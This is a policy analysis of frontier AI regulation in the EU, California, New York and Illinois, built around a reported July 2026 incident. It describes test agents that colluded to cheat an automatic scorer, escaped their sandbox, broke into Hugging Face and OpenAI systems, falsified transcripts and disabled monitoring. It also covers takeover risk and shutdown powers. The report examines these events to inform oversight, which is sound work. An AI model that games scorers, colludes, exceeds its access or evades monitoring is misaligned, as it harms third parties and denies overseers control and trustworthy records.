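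Those rules are weaker once an audit ends. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after finishing. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later, which matters in a field with few employers and very high salaries.

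Supporters of these laws compare them with financial auditing, in which companies also pay their own auditors. At a hearing on AB 1405 summarised by Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argued that businesses could not work without audited accounts. But the auditors of public companies are regularly inspected by a board that Congress created in 2002, after Arthur Andersen failed to stop the accounting fraud at Enron. AB 1405 provides for no routine inspections, although it lets California's agency investigate an auditor after a complaint and remove it from the registry.

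A state could also charge developers a fee and choose the auditor itself. Developers would still pay for the audit but could no longer pick a lenient auditor. From 2027, Illinois will charge large developers fees to fund its disclosure scheme, but will let them choose their own auditors.

### Too few auditors and too few standards

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" at the same hearing. Its witness argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards and ways to judge auditors, so a registry would encourage questionable audits and "breed distrust". The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group, also opposed the bill. The Chamber's complaint is partly justified, because the final act requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only to the extent that appropriate ones exist. But standards tend to develop out of practice, and few people will write good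 ones for a service without customers. SB 813 is meant to speed this up by requiring working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Finding qualified people is harder than writing standards. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models, and the careers of their contributors illustrate the difficulty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California Report, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the study, has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen now works for the state office that receives incident reports. Such moves are normal in a young field, but they leave fewer experts with no ties to a developer or a regulator.

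The shortage may not affect every kind of check equally. An experienced accountant can establish whether a promised test took place, who approved the launch and whether the records match the published summary, but judging whether the test was any good takes a specialist. AB 1405 lets licensed accounting firms follow their existing professional rules instead of many of its own. Illinois will need few audits in any case. The EU's AI Office sent its August safety questions to about ten companies, and if a similar number qualify as large developers in Illinois, the state will need about ten audits a year.

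The shortage of evaluators is more serious for tests of the models themselves, and the Code of Practice makes an exception for it. A company that searches early but cannot find a qualified external evaluator may go ahead without one, as long as it allows for the added uncertainty. Without the exception, a lack of evaluators could keep a harmless model off the market. But the exception also gives a company that would rather not be tested a reason to search half-heartedly, and the AI Office would have to rely on the company's own account to judge whether it had searched properly.

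## Do the rules reach a model before it is released?

The rules cover unreleased models only in part. EU law requires providers to manage risks that arise during development, but it exempts research and testing, and lawyers dispute how it applies to a model that never goes on sale. California requires the largest developers to summarise the risks of using their models internally, but most of its incident-reporting rules apply only after someone has died or been injured. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and a model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage.

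### What happened, and whom OpenAI told

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no open connection to the internet. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August names two models: a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also sells, and a research prototype that only a few employees used.

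Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. The first two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another non-profit. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others.

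| Date in 2026 | Event | Whom OpenAI told, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs have got onto the internet without permission; an internal team notices at about this time | Nobody outside |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they decide it need not stop | Nobody outside |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service, and take it offline | The maker of the software, on 6 July, about the flaw |
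| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume, and agents get onto the internet again | Nobody outside |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nobody outside |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a first account | The public |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, and nobody is known to have been hurt. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and said it had informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

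The evidence about the agents is better than the evidence about the company. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Their review did not cover the warnings in May or the company's own investigation. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI to learn who knew what before the attack, and the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

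Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta reported that a model under test had hacked real systems. The day before announcing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

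### Does the EU AI Act apply to a prototype?

The AI Act appears not to cover the prototype. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they go on the market. The Act's definition of a GPAI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. ExploitGym was a test, and OpenAI never put the prototype on the market.

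The Commission takes a broader view. Its guidelines treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life, and it expects providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk from then on. The Act partly supports this view. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold. Early notification would make little sense if the Act applied only after launch. OpenAI also signed the Code of Practice, which requires tests during development and incident reporting throughout a model's life.

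The two views are compatible for a model on its way to market. It is reasonable to require a company that launches a model in September to show that it assessed the model's risks in July, even if nobody could have penalised it in July. But the prototype was never going to be launched, so there is no later sale to which the earlier duties could attach.

A Commission official has said that the Act applies once a model under test affects the EU market. The practical case for this is strong, because Hugging Face has many European users and an agent loose on the internet can harm them whether or not its developer sells the model. The legal case is weaker. The Act's duties depend on a provider placing a model on the market, which it defines in terms of supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of business. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not supply the prototype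 to Hugging Face or anyone else.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the attack probably does not count as such testing, even though its target was a working company. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data about a system in its intended use, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside a simulated environment. Recital 97 offers the Commission a better argument. It suggests that purely internal use escapes the duties only if it does not affect people's rights, so the Commission's position would improve if the agents had read Europeans' personal data. But a recital helps courts interpret the law and cannot create a duty by itself.

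OpenAI would find it harder to exclude GPT-5.6 Sol from the rules. One agent running on that model executed code on a Hugging Face server, and others read private data. If OpenAI was already selling the model in the EU, it could not argue that the test took place before the sale. Switching off the filters would not make it a different model under the guidelines, which treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model.

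The same rule could also cover the prototype, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If both came from one pre-training run, the guidelines would treat them as a single model, and that model would be on the market. A similar question arises for another unreleased model, which agents were using on 19 July when they regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, but was distinct because it had different post-training. The guidelines do not treat a model as separate on that basis.

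If the duties applied, the Code gave OpenAI five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, which would make the first report due by 25 July. An official could also argue that the agents' takeover of an internal service, which staff discovered on 5 July, was a serious breach. A report on it would have been due by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI filed incident reports with the Commission, but in November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been.

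### California's definition of an incident

SB 53 also applies before release. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If the prototype took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, it was a frontier model under the law even though no customer ever used it.

The duty to report is much narrower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report.

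| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury" | Does not fit: there was no known injury, and the agents were after Hugging Face's systems |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Does not fit: the harm was far below 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage |
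| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been injured |
| A model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Arguable |

The fourth kind of incident, which involves deception, requires no injury. The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) partly explains, and it must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

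The law's exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, such as an exercise that tempts it to disable its own monitoring. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which was designed to make models hack, so deception during that test could still count. KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation.

Wijk and colleagues found some deception. At least 20% of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained successful, small-scale falsifications. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automatic test scorer, not a safety control, and the agents' stated reasoning supports this in the cases the researchers saw. The state could reply that a falsified record misleads anyone who relies on it, including security staff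 investigating an attack.

The state would have a more direct argument based on a later disclosure. In October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Interference with monitoring is closer to what the fourth category describes, and the exclusion for evaluations would not apply if it happened during ordinary work. The state would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

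Nobody seems to have treated the July attack as reportable. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, says that neither this incident nor the similar ones at Anthropic and Meta triggered California's law, SB 53. Part of the reason, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, is that lawmakers amended the bill to limit certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The change spares developers from reporting every odd test result, but it also means that officials may not learn of a dangerous weakness until someone has been seriously hurt.

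Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong and that he had needed a bill the governor would sign. In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) suspected mixed motives, since tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. That suspicion is reasonable for expensive requirements such as audits, but less convincing for a duty to report that an agent has escaped, because a developer with no escapes would have nothing to report.

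### Reports on internal use

SB 53 also reaches unreleased models by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes these as due every three months, though the statute also lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. Each developer must also explain in its public framework how it manages the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight.

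These duties applied to OpenAI for six months before the attack. They were unlikely to produce a warning, because the office receives the company's conclusions, not its security logs. A summary written at the end of June could have mentioned the May escapes only if the people writing it knew about them and thought them important. OpenAI says in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages to one another were.

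The law also doesn't define "internal use". Engineers who write software with an unreleased model are plainly using it. But the wording lets a developer argue that running a model through a hacking test is part of developing it, and so doesn't have to be included in a summary. That would be odd, because a test with the filters off can be riskier than ordinary work. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how companies interpret the term.

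The attorney general may have a case based on the framework that does not depend on how SB 53 defines an incident. If OpenAI promised particular controls on internal use in its framework and did not apply them, it broke SB 53 whether or not anyone was injured.

### The lawsuit

In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General's office, a member of the coalition, said that OpenAI had tested its model without reasonable controls. In September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation. His subpoena followed in October, although the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) appears to date it to September. The California Department of Justice announced the subpoena the day after serving it, in a statement that dates the attorneys general's 24 September letter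 to Congress to the previous month.

Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims.

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
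- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is one, because the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing in that way.

Neither claim is brought under SB 53, and none of the main press accounts of the suit mentions a breach of that law. SB 53 could still play a part, because a plaintiff can show that a practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law by pointing to a breach of another statute. The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. But it also asks the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and give up any profits from the alleged practices, which could matter far more to the company than a fine.

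The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 occasions on which agents escaped its control during testing. International Business Times UK cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted each case as one violation, the penalties against the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would come to about $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every person misled.

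The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It accuses the company of obstructing the investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

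OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, and would continue to do so.

The first part of that reply works better against a charge of unusual carelessness than against a charge of creating a danger. If every laboratory knew that agents might escape, the attack was easier to foresee, and foreseeability is central to the state's case. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that METR had reported months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The state can also use OpenAI's own timeline as evidence, especially the 27 June decision to let the run continue.

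OpenAI's strongest argument may be that a company has to find out how well its model can hack before it can choose suitable safeguards, and that the results mean little if the filters stay on during testing. If a court made such tests too risky, everyone could know less about the models that reach the public. But Bonta is suing over how OpenAI ran them, and a judge could order better isolation and monitoring without forbidding the tests.

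### Which authority could have prevented the attack?

Before 11 July, no public authority had both the information and the power to stop the tests, but OpenAI did. Its staff saw the warnings on 27 June and 5 July, and could have kept ExploitGym switched off instead of resuming hacking tests on 7 July.

California had the most usable powers. Its attorney general could have asked a court for an order under the Unfair Competition Law, which long predates frontier AI, but SB 53 gave him no routine way to learn that agents were escaping. On the strictest reading of the Code, the EU's AI Office might have received a report by 10 July. It could not have ordered anything then, because the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, twenty days after the attack ended. The US federal government had only voluntary testing arrangements and export controls, which are better suited to disputes about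 foreign customers than to sandbox faults. Britain's AISI can test a model but has no authority over a developer's own tests.

New York's and Illinois's laws, which take effect in January, will do little to change this. Their 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but Illinois copied California's definitions, so a developer there could decide that it had no duty to report an identical attack. The definition matters more here than the deadline. If a law had required OpenAI to report any escape from a test environment, a 72-hour deadline starting on 5 July would have expired on 8 July, three days before the attack. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

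An official who received that report would have needed the power to act on it. The pending FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's internal use, but only for an imminent risk of catastrophe. The known facts on 6 July were that a software service had been compromised and some agents had found a way to cheat. Few officials would have seen these as a threat to fifty lives or a billion dollars of property. A narrower power, such as ordering a halt to hacking tests until the developer showed that its sandbox was secure, would have been more suitable. OpenAI imposed much the same restriction on itself on 20 July, when it blocked ExploitGym from running. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the prototype.

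## Can the rules keep up with the pace of capability progress?

Legislators have taken between one year and more than five to turn a proposal into enforceable duties for frontier developers. Meanwhile, according to the non-profit evaluator METR, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete has doubled every few months. A general duty to assess and reduce risk still applies when models improve, but a compute threshold, a list of reportable incidents or a yearly inspection can fall behind. In 2026 developers themselves imposed most of the restraints on new models, and no public evidence suggests that a law required them to.

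### From proposal to duty

| Measure | Starting point | Duties begin | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for GPAI models | June 2023, Parliament's proposal on foundation models | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | 26 months; 38 months to the first possible fine |
| California SB 53 | January 2025, bill introduced | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025, bill introduced | January 2027 | 22 months |
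| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026, signature | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | 6 months; 18 months to the audit duty |

The measured delay depends on the starting point. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could fine a GPAI provider. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, so California took 23 months if the count starts with that bill, which was vetoed. The Illinois figures leave out the bill's time in the legislature.

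California moved quickly partly because SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow documents that the leading ones already had. Duties that depend on new institutions take longer. Illinois needs qualified auditors, and New York needs an office to write its rules.

### From minutes to days

METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the task length at which it estimates the model succeeds half the time. Task length is how long skilled people take when METR times them on the same tasks, which are mostly in software. GPT-4, the leading model when Parliament made its proposal in June 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The time horizon had therefore grown more than 270-fold before the Commission could impose any fines.

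The estimated rate of progress depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024, for the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. Later estimates from Anthropic and the UK's AISI are about four months. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and a correction to its method in March cut some recent results by up to 20%. A model that succeeds half the time is too unreliable for most jobs, though it may suit an attacker who can try again.

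Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The rise looks steadier than METR's curve, but the scale has no natural unit, so a 10% higher score does not mean a model is 10% more capable or dangerous.

### 544 days in Illinois

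Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and its audit duty starts 544 days later, on 1 January 2028. If the time horizon doubles every 196.5 days, it will grow about 7-fold in that period. If it doubles every four months, it will grow about 22-fold. If a model could finish a 16-hour task on the day of the signature, a successor could handle a task of nearly three working weeks by the start of the audit duty in the first case, and nearly nine in the second.

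Both figures extend a past trend beyond the range that METR can measure, so neither is a forecast. The result changes threefold depending on which trend is used. Progress might slow if developers run short of chips or hold back on purpose, or it might speed up if AI systems accelerate the research. Task length is also a poor guide to some dangers, because a model could give lethal advice about a pathogen in a one-minute answer.

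The same arithmetic applies to duties that recur.

| Interval | Growth if doubling takes 196.5 days | Growth if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, for California's internal-use summaries | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Six months, for Model Reports under the EU's Code | 1.9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| One year, for Illinois audits | 3.6-fold | 8-fold |
| Two years, for the Commission's review of the Code | 13-fold | 64-fold |

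Fast progress makes a yearly audit less informative, because a test that the company promised to run may become too easy for its models before the next audit.

### Changes that need no new statute

The Commission can amend parts of the AI Act by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission can change the compute threshold, the criteria for designating models and the list of documents that providers must keep, but it cannot add duties to Article 55. It could therefore extend the existing duties to models trained with less compute fairly quickly, but it would need a new law to make developers wait before using one model to build the next.

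A revised Code of Practice could add new tests or shorten reporting deadlines. The Commission's two-year target for considering an update falls in mid-2027. A company that disliked the new text could refuse to sign it, as Meta did with the first version, but would still have to comply with Article 55. The AI Office is at least watching the relevant trends, and Uuk reports that in November it gave the Advisory Forum an overview of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

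California's Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). New York gave its supervisory office the power to write rules, so it may be able to move faster than California, unless a company persuades a court that a rule goes beyond the statute.

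Regulators can do little with flexible powers if they lack the staff to use them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI, the American institute, to test models before release. A developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's staff could keep pace with releases. The paper also suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government testers could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

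### California's proposals of November 2026

In September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He told agencies to speed up California's two auditing laws and convened experts to update the state's rules. He also asked them to study how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm.

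The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a system in which the state, not the companies, sets baseline standards, and independent bodies test models during training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further changes:

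- The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and more kinds of incident would count.
- The state would license auditors, could revoke their licences, and might assign them to companies.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the practice.
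- Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

The idea of assigning auditors is meant to address a problem that auditors report. METR employee Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues.

State officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger passed. CalMatters adds that the power is meant for companies that refuse to act themselves.

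The loss-of-control ground for a shutdown could matter more than the catastrophe ground, because officials might have used it against OpenAI's escaping agents in early July 2026. They would still have needed to know about the escapes, so the wider incident reporting matters as much as the shutdown power.

An order to shut down an AI system might be difficult to carry out. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a runaway system's electricity quickly. Officials might not know which data centre the system was running in, and in two recent cases backup generators kept data centres running when the grid connection failed. Cutting power is most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, and even then officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Colgan and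 colleagues object that policy proposals concentrate on who decides to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. California's demand that developers demonstrate a working shutdown partly addresses this objection, but it would not help with stolen weights.

None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the legislature after he takes office in January. An ordinary California bill signed in 2027 would usually take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing, wants Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

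### Who ordered the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI launched a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

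Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At a four-month doubling time, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

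The companies took all of these decisions themselves, though the law may have influenced them. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code, which forbids a company from proceeding with a model whose risk it judges unacceptable, and SB 53 would bind OpenAI to any promise to halt that it had put in its framework. But both duties depend on the company's own judgement of the risk. If OpenAI had judged GPT-6.1 Astra acceptable, no American official could have used a frontier safety law to stop the launch. The Commerce letter that took Claude Fable 5 off the market relied on export controls instead.

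Outsiders have little way of checking such a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. Anthropic also kept selling new products, including Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November. The best evidence that the delay is real is a securities filing of 26 October, which came before any disclosure of the delay under an AI law. In the filing, made before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen to delay pre-training for more than a month. A false statement in such a document carries legal risk.

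Competitors did not have to pause too. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* lists two new Google models from the same weeks in November. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company without that knowledge may end its pause too early or decide not to start one.

### Is there enough law already?

People who think the current rules suffice can point out that the rules have had little time to work. The Commission gained its power to fine in August, and two of the three state laws have not yet taken effect. If legislatures rewrite these laws before anyone has applied them, they won't learn how well the laws work. Article 55 also requires state-of-the-art evaluations, so the duty becomes more demanding as the science improves. Older law covers some gaps, and California's suit against OpenAI is testing this.

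Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, adds that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary remedies are less sweeping than people who predict catastrophe suggest. It sees little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

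Better isolation, an ordinary precaution, would probably have stopped those agents. The argument's weakness is that time will close only some of the gaps. The Commission's staff will gain experience, but SB 53's definition of an incident will still exclude escapes in which nobody gets hurt.

Both the American Enterprise Institute and Ziosi and colleagues favor collecting evidence before prescribing precautions, since detailed rules may soon be out of date. But Ziosi and colleagues do not regard SB 53 as final. They want more capacity for evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents to government, and a way to deal with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

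Anthropic supported the disclosure laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the pace of progress means "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". In a June 2026 essay, Amodei worried that early policy measures were at least a year behind the technology. California's schedule supports his concern, because its first public incident totals are due in 2027 and a law based on them could hardly apply before 2028. But lawmakers could still create an emergency shutdown power now, with court review, and wait for better evidence before writing detailed testing rules.

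Others think that stronger rules would do more harm than good. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules only companies with large legal teams can afford to follow would let incumbents write the terms and shut out rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also quotes his objection that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. High thresholds answer much of the first complaint, since Argil is unlikely to train a model above 10^26 FLOP. The second deserves more attention, because the government restricted Fable 5 without any published standard. It is a good reason to give developers a hearing and a quick appeal, which a statute can provide.

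Delay could also help China. Amodei estimates that American developers are at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and compulsory waits in each generation could reduce that lead. However, a developer can lose its lead overnight if someone steals its weights, and Anthropic says it is using its delay largely to prevent that. The objection is strongest against waiting periods and very weak against a duty to report an escape.

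### Licensing, pacing or a ban

Critics who find the rules far too weak are concerned that AI may soon speed up its own development. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could. He would probably slow development now, until governments and companies have the security and oversight to slow it more sharply later. His figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, but someone who put the chance at 2% might still want a reliable way to slow development in place before it is needed.

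The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified level of capability, which is narrower than stopping. In July 2026, employees of several laboratories signed a letter asking for the tools to pace AI internationally. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that Amodei signed the letter and Anthropic endorsed it. The AI Futures Project suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, since an international agreement may take longer.

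Amodei put forward a domestic version on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles he wants in federal law. Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government or licensed testers would examine models, and independent evaluators would work inside companies. An authority could block training or deployment if a model's safeguards fell short of its abilities, which comes close to a licence. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait.

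Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, with an exemption for safety research. The longer period would give people far more time to study a model than the four days AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra. Its effect would depend on how Congress drafted it. If the developer could sell the model during the wait, Congress would have to decide whether competitors could use it for the research the developer had to postpone. Someone would also have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic currently makes that distinction for itself.

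Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. One measure would be perplexity, which indicates how well a language model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity threshold would therefore share a weakness of compute thresholds, which missed DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's plan also relies on agreement between companies and names nobody to verify compliance. Amodei wants a statute because, he says in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), only law can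 secure widespread compliance.

Neither company asks for a halt, unlike supporters of the bills in Washington and London to ban superintelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that AI could be built safely. Supporters of a ban can agree that development should depend on safety and still ask who should judge whether it is safe, since a company that has just raised $81.3 billion from investors has strong reasons to remain confident.

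A ban or a strict limit on the pace of development in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Three non-profit groups have asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. After the American midterm elections, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to discuss the matter with the new Congress but said it would take time.
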